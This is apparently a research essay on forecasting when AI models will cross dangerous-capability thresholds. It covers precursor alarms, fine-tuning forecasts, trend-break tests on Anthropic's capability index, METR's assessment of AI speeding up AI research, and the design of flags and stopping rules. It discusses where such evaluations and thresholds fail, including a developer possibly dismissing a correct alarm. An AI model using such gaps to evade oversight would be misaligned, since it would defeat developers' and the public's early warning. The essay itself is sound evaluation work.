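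An alarm like this could save evaluation runs if the internal score takes little compute to measure. Suppose a developer runs an expensive test every 100 steps and the ability appears at step 6,500. Testing from the start takes 65 rounds, but waiting for an alarm that sounds 975 steps before the ability appears takes about ten. A developer who waited for the alarm would miss any ability that formed by another path. Calibrating the alarm also takes many training runs. Howe trained 118 small language models in all, while a company usually trains its largest model once.

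In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tried a similar forecast on larger public models. He estimated the ratio between the dates of the two heads from five Pythia models (1.241), fixed it, and predicted when induction had appeared in six others. The median error was 5%, and the largest of the six had about a billion parameters. Repeating the date from the first five might have worked nearly as well, because all six were also Pythia models, and Howe found that the Pythia models he examined made the jump at the same point in training. OLMo-1B, a model from another family, is better evidence, with a ratio of 1.244. These models were already public, so the results Dong predicted already existed, though he had not measured them.

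Neither study comes close to providing early warning of a dangerous ability in a frontier model. Every language model of reasonable size learns induction early in training, and researchers have known about its precursor since 2022. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. For example, nobody has identified a component that forms before a model becomes able to break into a hardened network, so a developer would not know what to monitor. Barez and colleagues also describe forecasting of safety-relevant jumps as underdeveloped.

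### Predicting a task from its component skills

An evaluator who cannot identify the internal parts of an ability may still be able to list the skills it requires. The evaluator can then multiply the success rates of the steps, as for the 32-step cyber range, to get the chance of completing the task. A task with ten independent steps has an 11% chance of completion if each step succeeds 80% of the time, and a 60% chance if each succeeds 95% of the time.

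Testing steps individually can reduce the number of full attempts needed. Suppose a full attempt at a ten-step task takes as much effort as ten single-step tests, and the true success rate per step is 80%. If an evaluator estimates the completion rate from ten full attempts, the standard error is 9.8 percentage points, and there is a 32% chance that all ten fail. Using the same effort for 100 single-step tests reduces the standard error to 5.4 points. The evaluator would need about 33 full attempts to match that.

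The reduction in observations depends on success at each step being independent of success at the others. If it isn't, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the model never makes a mistake on half the tasks and succeeds at 60% of steps on the other half. Its average is still 80% per step, and it completes 50% of the tasks, but an evaluator who multiplied the average across steps would predict only 11%.

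A model can also have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that a model has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) measures the resulting gap by comparing a model's direct answers with its answers when a visual skill and a textual skill are prompted in separate calls. A model that succeeds on 95% of isolated steps would complete a ten-step task 60% of the time if only the steps could fail, but 38% of the time if each of the nine links between steps also had a 95% success rate. For agents, *SkillCraft* (2026) reports that nested combinations of skills are less reliable because errors accumulate.

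The most direct test of this route was discouraging. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems that require several steps of reasoning. Scores stayed near zero up to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs of training compute and then rose suddenly. A linear regression fitted without the five best models predicted those models' accuracy on every intermediate step but not on the final one, even though that step was simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

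A straight line is a poor choice for the final step of the forecast if errors compound across the steps of a task. In the ten-step example, a line through the completion rates at 80% and 85% success per step would predict 38% completion at 95%, but the true rate is 60%. It would be better to extrapolate the success rate of each step and then multiply the rates. The Korean study left its strongest models out of the fit, which makes it a reasonable backtest, but it was not a real forecast because all 19 models already existed. It also needed results on every step of every problem, so it did not show that the method reduces the number of runs needed.

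### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that with more examples the ability appears in even weaker ones. They use this shift to predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, somewhat as hinted scaling laws use the effect of hints.

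They assume that performance stays flat until the loss $L$ on general text falls below a value $E$, then improves in a straight line:

$$\text{performance} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants to fit. The forecaster fine-tunes several saved versions of a small model on different amounts of data, fits the curve, and reduces $D$ to the few examples an ordinary prompt can hold. The resulting $E$ is the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

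Snell and colleagues fitted this to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that performed near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), they could predict when the ability would appear using models trained with about a quarter of the compute it required. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models trained with about half the compute. A developer that quadrupled its training compute every year would therefore get about a year of warning on MMLU and GSM8K.

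They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true loss (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). That tolerance can be wide. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, they equated a reduction of 0.15 nats with growing from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. At the same rate, 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold difference in size. The difference would be smaller for the weaker models in the main test, and many of their errors were well below 0.1 nats.

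All three available sizes of LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2% on a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast, because that would require training a much larger model on the same data. Their successful predictions were all about models that already existed.

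*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, cautions that the method can forecast only up to about four times the compute, and that nobody knows whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. This difference matters for a capability threshold because, if the weaker model already has the ability, anyone who can fine-tune it may be able to use that ability now, and a forecast about the next model comes too late.

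Like other forecasts based on loss, this one may fail for models that were trained differently. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared variants of a one-billion-parameter model. A standard measurement taken before fine-tuning mispredicted their performance afterwards more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Fine-tuning can save a developer from having to train a larger model to see what it can do, but it requires more evaluation runs. Ten saved versions and six amounts of data make 60 fine-tuned models, each of which needs testing. Snell and colleagues found that far fewer sometimes gave accurate predictions, so choosing versions better could reduce the amount of testing. The forecaster also needs hundreds of worked examples of the task, which would be scarce and dangerous to collect for serious cyberattacks.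 Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

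## When the trend changes: tests for acceleration in AI capability

Most of the forecasts described so far need fewer observations because they assume that a trend will continue. A trend break, meaning a lasting change in the rate or form of progress, makes such a forecast wrong, and a team that has cut back its testing has fewer results that could reveal the break. Suppose an ability doubles every seven months and the threshold is four doublings away. The team expects 28 months to prepare, but if the doubling time halves the next day, it has only 14.

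### Eight curves for the same data

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether progress had already sped up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Form ($t$ is time) | Pace of progress |
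|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data favour it | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Rises, depending on $p$ |
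| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error in predicting the later data. It then added one observation to the early data and repeated both steps. The main score, chosen in advance, was the average error up to six months ahead.

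Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, with WeirdML the exception. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a single growth rate. This is little help to a team that needs a date, because curves that agree six months ahead can be far apart after three years.

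The backtest also makes the winning curve look better than it should. Each fit excludes later scores, but Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, knowing what had happened. The first fit to the ECI used data up to June 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, so nobody forecasting in June would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. The result does show that knowing what kind of model was coming would have improved the forecast a lot. Epoch AI cautions that the "reasoning model" label covers several changes in the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it's unclear which of them a forecaster should watch for next time.

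The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

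### Anthropic's capability index

In April, Anthropic used a trend of this kind to help judge whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for AI research, which is AI itself roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had previously given each model a set of automated research tasks and treated failure as proof that the model was not yet dangerous, but this method stopped working because recent models pass nearly all of the tasks.

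Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the replacement, a version of the ECI called the AECI. It uses an item response model to place about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Most of the AI models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Anthropic then fits one line to its models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

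Although the data include hundreds of benchmarks, the trend uses only the models that set a new record for Anthropic, of which there were eight up to Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one therefore depends heavily on where the second line starts. If it starts at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, and if it starts at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

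The earlier slope is nearly the same in both cases. The later slope more than doubles because, with the break at Opus 4.6, the second line is fitted to only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have given a ratio of about 2.9. The ratio is too sensitive to the announcement date to show whether the rate of progress has doubled.

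Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

More benchmarks would not fix the shortage of models. Suppose the old pace is exactly 14 points a year and the new pace is 28. Three new models arrive at equal intervals over six months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The standard error of the new slope is

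$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0^2 + 0.25^2}} \approx 5.7$$

points a year, so 95% of estimated ratios would fall between 1.2 and 2.8. Five models in the same six months would only reduce the standard error to 5.1. Three models spread over a full year would halve it and narrow the range to between 1.6 and 2.4. As with Brock and Carpenter's simulated lake, a longer record helps most, and for a developer that means waiting while the thing it wants warning of may already be under way.

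To check for false alarms, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it came out. This is the right test, but the system card does not report how many false alarms there were.

Anthropic uses the slope to rule out that the threshold has been crossed. It reasons that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it. This holds only if nothing else is slowing progress. AI could double researchers' output just as new ideas became harder to find, leaving the slope unchanged.

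### Four reasons for not crossing the threshold

The slope had increased, so Anthropic could not use it to rule anything out. But the company gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct argument was that people had made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that it can't substantiate this publicly because the details are sensitive, though it gave some outside reviewers more information. The argument covers only gains that someone could trace to a particular advance. If AI had made every experiment a little quicker to set up, interviews about breakthroughs would not reveal it.

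Anthropic also argued that the slope measures the past, since the rise up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, and any help from AI came from earlier models. That is correct, but it makes the index less useful as an early warning, because the slope can show a model's effect only after the developer has used that model to build others. For the same reason, a straight line in April would not have shown that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, so the slope is weaker evidence for ruling out the threshold than Anthropic suggests.

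The next argument concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that progress also needs computing power to test ideas, and that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. To see what this implies, suppose that overall progress speeds up by a factor

$$P = U^{\,e}$$

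when AI multiplies researchers' output by $U$. If $U = 40$ is needed for $P = 2$, then $e$ is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 1.3.

Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument with very different numbers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through both better methods and larger training runs, so doubling the overall rate of progress through methods alone requires improving them two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Those figures put $e$ between 0.32 and 0.5, and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2.0. At the top of that range, Mythos Preview had already reached the threshold.

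Neither value of $e$ was measured directly, and $U$ is uncertain too. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

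Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and each contribution turned out to be smaller or less independent than it first seemed. This is good evidence that the model hadn't made a few major discoveries, but weaker evidence against acceleration in general, which could come from thousands of minor contributions that nobody thought worth reporting.

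Anthropic based the decision mainly on daily experience with the model, rather than on any of these. The model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and found a similar survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and such answers are hard to calibrate. METR also thought the overall argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic says it was less confident in its April conclusion than in its conclusion for any earlier model.

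### From April to October

The next few models gave little evidence about whether the bend would last. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview had scored about 5.8 points above it. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its extra size.

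Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't count towards the trend. Opus 4.8 wouldn't count either, because Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 5 presumably wouldn't count, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, according to Anthropic, so together they add at most one point. These five products had therefore added at most one observation to the trend by late July.

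In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

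The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it determines whether a threshold worded as a doubling has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

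METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that these data included scores for unreleased models, which gave METR more points on the trend than an outsider would have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

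When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

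METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, and that other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Readers can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

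The estimate surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had built a detailed structural model of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

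They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Before the update, the one with the earliest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates moved later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than was typical of the futures selected on the November figure alone. They reached no strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

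Such a model lets a forecaster estimate a date from very few observations, but each observation can then change the date a lot. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised forecasters for reacting so strongly to the exact points on the AECI graph, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He still thought shorter timelines were right.

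The productivity argument from April held up better than one might expect. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimated their uplift at about 12 times by the autumn. With $e = 0.19$, that uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's figures. Anthropic's low estimate of $e$ is therefore compatible with the later data if the staff's estimate of their own uplift is right. Cotra estimates that sustaining a doubled pace now takes an uplift of about 10 times, because the easier ideas have already been found.

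Cotra, who also works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Early warning or one-off jump

In April, a permanent jump and a lasting change of pace looked almost the same. The old trend was 13.6 points a year. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the pace had doubled when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the gap should have reached 5.0 points by Mythos Preview's release and should keep growing.

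| Date | Gap above the old line after a single jump | Gap if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 7 October 2026 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

Mythos Preview's margin of error was too large for anyone to tell 5.0 from 5.8 in April. After six more months of frontier models, the two cases would differ by six points. METR found that the faster pace had continued, which is evidence against a jump alone.

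It does not exclude a jump followed by a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph informally and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the pace also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. On this reading, progress did speed up, but by well under a doubling for much of 2026. Opus 4.7 is also consistent with this reading, since a smaller model would not show a jump that came from size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay points out that this might refer only to the slope, in which case a single unusually large model could still have produced a jump.

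The cause of a trend break is harder to establish than its shape. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had their own break that year, when they too began improving about twice as fast. AI agents were then too weak to have caused it, and the usual explanation is reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, so perhaps the company got the same benefit later. If so, the slope ratio would be a false alarm for a threshold about AI speeding up AI research, as the OpenAI break certainly would have been.

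METR's account is compatible with this, because it attributes the start of the acceleration partly to other factors. METR disagrees about the present, based on evidence that is mostly secret. A delayed benefit from reasoning training could also be followed by growing help from AI without any visible change in the slope.

Computing power for experiments is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

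$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The argument depends on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy. It's also debatable whether the extra computing power counts as a separate cause if the company bought it because AI had made it more useful. That choice could determine whether a threshold that depends on why progress sped up has been crossed.

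I would therefore separate three uses of the April measurement.

The sign of a faster pace was useful as a reason to investigate because it came seven months before METR's report and Anthropic's own statement that the threshold might be imminent. It was too uncertain to use as a forecast, and Anthropic said at the time that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. In April, the evidence could not establish whether AI was speeding up AI research, and the public data still don't settle the matter.

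### What outsiders can check

METR's time horizons are the obvious second measure because they come from different tasks, but they could not confirm the April jump. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the time-horizon trend at a 50% success rate and on it or slightly below it at 80%. For Mythos Preview, Todd used the usual relation between the AECI and time horizons to estimate a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30 hours. Because this estimate was inferred from the AECI, it is also not an independent check on the AECI.

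METR had already enlarged its task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR reports that the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. If horizons double every three and a half months, a factor of 2.3 still corresponds to about four months of progress.

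The new version also changed the apparent growth rate. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but based on only six models. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at ten-fold a year, a doubling about every three and a half months. Some of that difference may come from the tasks.

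*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would therefore become 5.8 months on the new ones for the same models. This false acceleration is noticeable but explains only a minor part of the fall to three and a half months.

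Seven models are too few to measure such a change of scale well. Costa calculates that with seven, only a departure of about 25% could be detected reliably. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 shared models for METR's two versions, and about 23 for two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These figures assume that extra models would be as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. METR re-estimated 14 models on its new tasks, which is more than the seven Costa used but less than half of the 31 needed to detect a 10% change.

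Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. Costa describes its 62 AI systems as "an audit sample, not a census", so the exact percentages could change with a different selection. METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, so an error in METR's tasks or scoring would affect most forecasts based on a record like this one.

The gaps in the record follow a pattern that more sampling would not remove. All 35 open-weight systems in the audit have an estimate of training compute, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including every closed model released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a horizon. An outsider fitting a scaling law to time horizons would have only those seven points, and could not use them to test whether Mythos Preview scored so well because it was bigger.

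## Designing a flag that needs fewer evaluation runs

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, about a week after warning them that it might soon do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

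Anthropic had good reason to rely on a forecast, since benchmark trends lag behind the research and the company admitted that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecast later, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. An evaluation team can avoid this problem by fixing a rule before the results arrive. A flag is a decision, under such a rule, to report that a model has crossed a threshold or soon will.

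### A procedure

A team could work as follows.

1. Define the threshold as a number on a scale that covers several generations of models.
2. Write down the structural assumptions, such as a steady rate of progress, and how likely each one is to be false.
3. Choose the models and tasks that will reduce the uncertainty most, and keep a few tasks that no model has passed.
4. After testing each model, update the forecast of when a model will reach the threshold.
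5. Compare each new result with the forecast made before it, and look for signs that an assumption has failed.
6. Flag when the probability of a crossing within the required lead time passes a level set in advance.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, and testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. The scale also has to stay consistent when the tasks change. When a team replaces a benchmark, Costa recommends testing a panel of models on both versions, with the models chosen to cover the whole range of old scores.

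The assumptions need probabilities because different structures can fit the same data. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted separate components for base models and reasoning, and forecast a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough came. METR's exponential trend, fitted to similar data, kept rising. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still fast and getting harder to measure, so a team that had treated the plateau as certain would have been unprepared.

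A further reason for keeping some very hard tasks comes from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They describe a set of tests by its sensitivity $r$ at each level of ability. If $r$ is constant, the tests detect a model that is $d$ points past the threshold with probability

$$1 - e^{-rd}$$

With $r = 0.2$, a model five points past the threshold has a 63% chance of being detected. If the team has no tests above a certain level, $r$ is zero above that level, and further ability does not raise the chance of detection. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting effort between tests near the current frontier and more severe ones.

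### An invented example

Suppose a team measures the ability of one new model every two months. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the threshold is 12 points above the current level. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team needs the slope, the number of points gained per month. If $t$ is the month of each measurement and $\bar{t}$ the average month, the standard error of the fitted slope is

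$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\sum (t-\bar{t})^2}}$$

Four models, at months 0, 2, 4 and 6, lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from their average date. The squares of these distances add up to 20, so the error is 0.45 points a month. With eight models the squares add up to 168 and the error falls to 0.15, but the record then has to cover 14 months.

The team has only four models, so it adds a structural assumption. From earlier trends, it expects ability to rise by 1.0 point a month, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An expectation formed before seeing the new data is called a prior. The team combines the two sources by weighting each by one divided by its squared error, which gives the prior a weight of 44.4 and the four models a weight of 5. The combined error is $1/\sqrt{49.4}$, or 0.14, so the prior reduces the error about as much as adding four more models would.

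It also has nine times as much influence as the data. If the four models show a slope of 2.0, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{44.4 \times 1.0 + 5 \times 2.0}{49.4} = 1.10$$

At 1.10 points a month, a model would cross the threshold in 10.9 months. If the true slope is 2.0, it will cross in 6 months. The calculated error is still 0.14, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the data and the prior disagree. A team that looked only at the error would think its forecast was precise.

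To fix this, the team allows in advance for a change of pace. It gives 90% of its prior to slopes around 1.0 and 10% to slopes around 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. Measurement error and variation in the true slope both spread observed slopes around these centres, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.47$. An observed slope of 2.0 is at the centre for a doubled pace but 2.1 standard deviations above the centre for the old pace, so it is about 9.5 times as likely under the doubled pace. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 9.5 to 9, and the probability of a doubled pace rises from 10% to about 51%.

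The forecast now has two peaks, one at about six months and one at about eleven, so a single average date would describe neither. A fifth model would help a lot. If the fitted slope stays at 2.0 once that model is included, the probability of a doubled pace rises to 87%, and if the slope drops to 1.55, the probability falls to 14%. But waiting for that model would take two of the six months the team may have left.

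A weight of 10% on the doubled pace may be too low. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their own index and found that the slope had risen by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. If the team starts with 25% instead, the same four models raise it to 76%.

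### What the errors cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a practical reason for setting thresholds early: measures against biological or cyber risks can need a lot of resources and lead time. Suppose the invented team needs six months to prepare its safeguards. Its next measurement is two months away, so it has to ask now whether a crossing is likely within eight months. A crossing that soon would require a slope of at least 1.5.

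Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the loss that a timely flag would prevent. If the probability of a crossing is $p$, flagging is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag when the probability of a crossing reaches 10%. The table shows how often the team would flag under this rule, treating the 12-point distance as known.

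| Method | Flags if the true slope is 1.0 (false alarm) | Flags if the true slope is 2.0 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, no prior | 56% | 99% |
| Four models, prior of 1.0 only | Almost never | Almost never |
| Four models, 10% of the prior on a doubled pace | 13% | 87% |
| Eight models, no prior | 2.5% | Almost always |

The narrow prior avoids false alarms by giving the data little weight. With four models, the team would flag only if the observed slope exceeded 4.1, so it would miss the crossing it was trying to foresee. The mixed prior is much better, but eight models are better still. The prior replaces four models when the old pace continues but only partly replaces them when the pace changes.

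Raising the flag level to 50%, which would be right if both errors were equally harmful, cuts the mixed prior's false alarms from 13% to about 1%, but it also cuts correct flags from 87% to 51%. Nobody can put an exact figure on $M$ for a serious cyberattack, but a team can set different levels for different responses. A low probability is enough to justify running more tests, which costs little, while delaying a release needs a higher one.

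A developer may also be tempted to move the alert threshold after an alarm. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers an assessment and a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. Updating it is sensible after a false alarm, but a company under pressure to release a model could use the same rule to dismiss a correct alarm. Keeping the original threshold on record would let others check later whether the alarm was correct.

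### Stopping a test early

Sequential tests save runs by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is sufficient. An evaluator can't rely on an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, a nominal 5% false positive rate rises to about 14%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a group sequential test, a method from clinical trials. The evaluator chooses the maximum number of looks at the results in advance and applies a cut-off stricter than 5% at each look, about 1.6% for five looks, so that the overall error rate stays at 5%. On stored results from 206 models that interpret images and text, stopping when the confidence interval was within 2.5 points either side of the score saved 80% of the cost. Another rule stops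 testing as soon as the evaluator can be confident that a model is above or below a set threshold.

That rule saves the fewest runs on models near the threshold, which are the ones that matter most. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, a model that passes 70% of tasks needs roughly 20 independent tasks before an ordinary 95% interval excludes 50%, while one that passes 55% needs about 380. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two models, where a close result may require almost the whole benchmark.

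Stopping once the interval is narrow enough has a different weakness, because a run of failures narrows the interval quickly and the rule can then miss rare successes. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a rule that stops when a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is less than 5 points wide. To avoid missing rare successes, the rule multiplies the width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In nine set-ups with about 2,000 planned trials each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by 0.6 points on average.

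If attempts are independent and there is no earlier information, this raises the number of consecutive failures needed before stopping from about 70 to about 350. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still have only a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in 350 attempts. None of the nine set-ups had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, so Pilditch tested it separately.

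Pilditch assumes that tasks come in random order and warns that choosing them adaptively may invalidate the decision to stop. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses tasks adaptively but uses intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Ordinary adaptive methods generally do not provide such intervals.

### Detecting a change of pace

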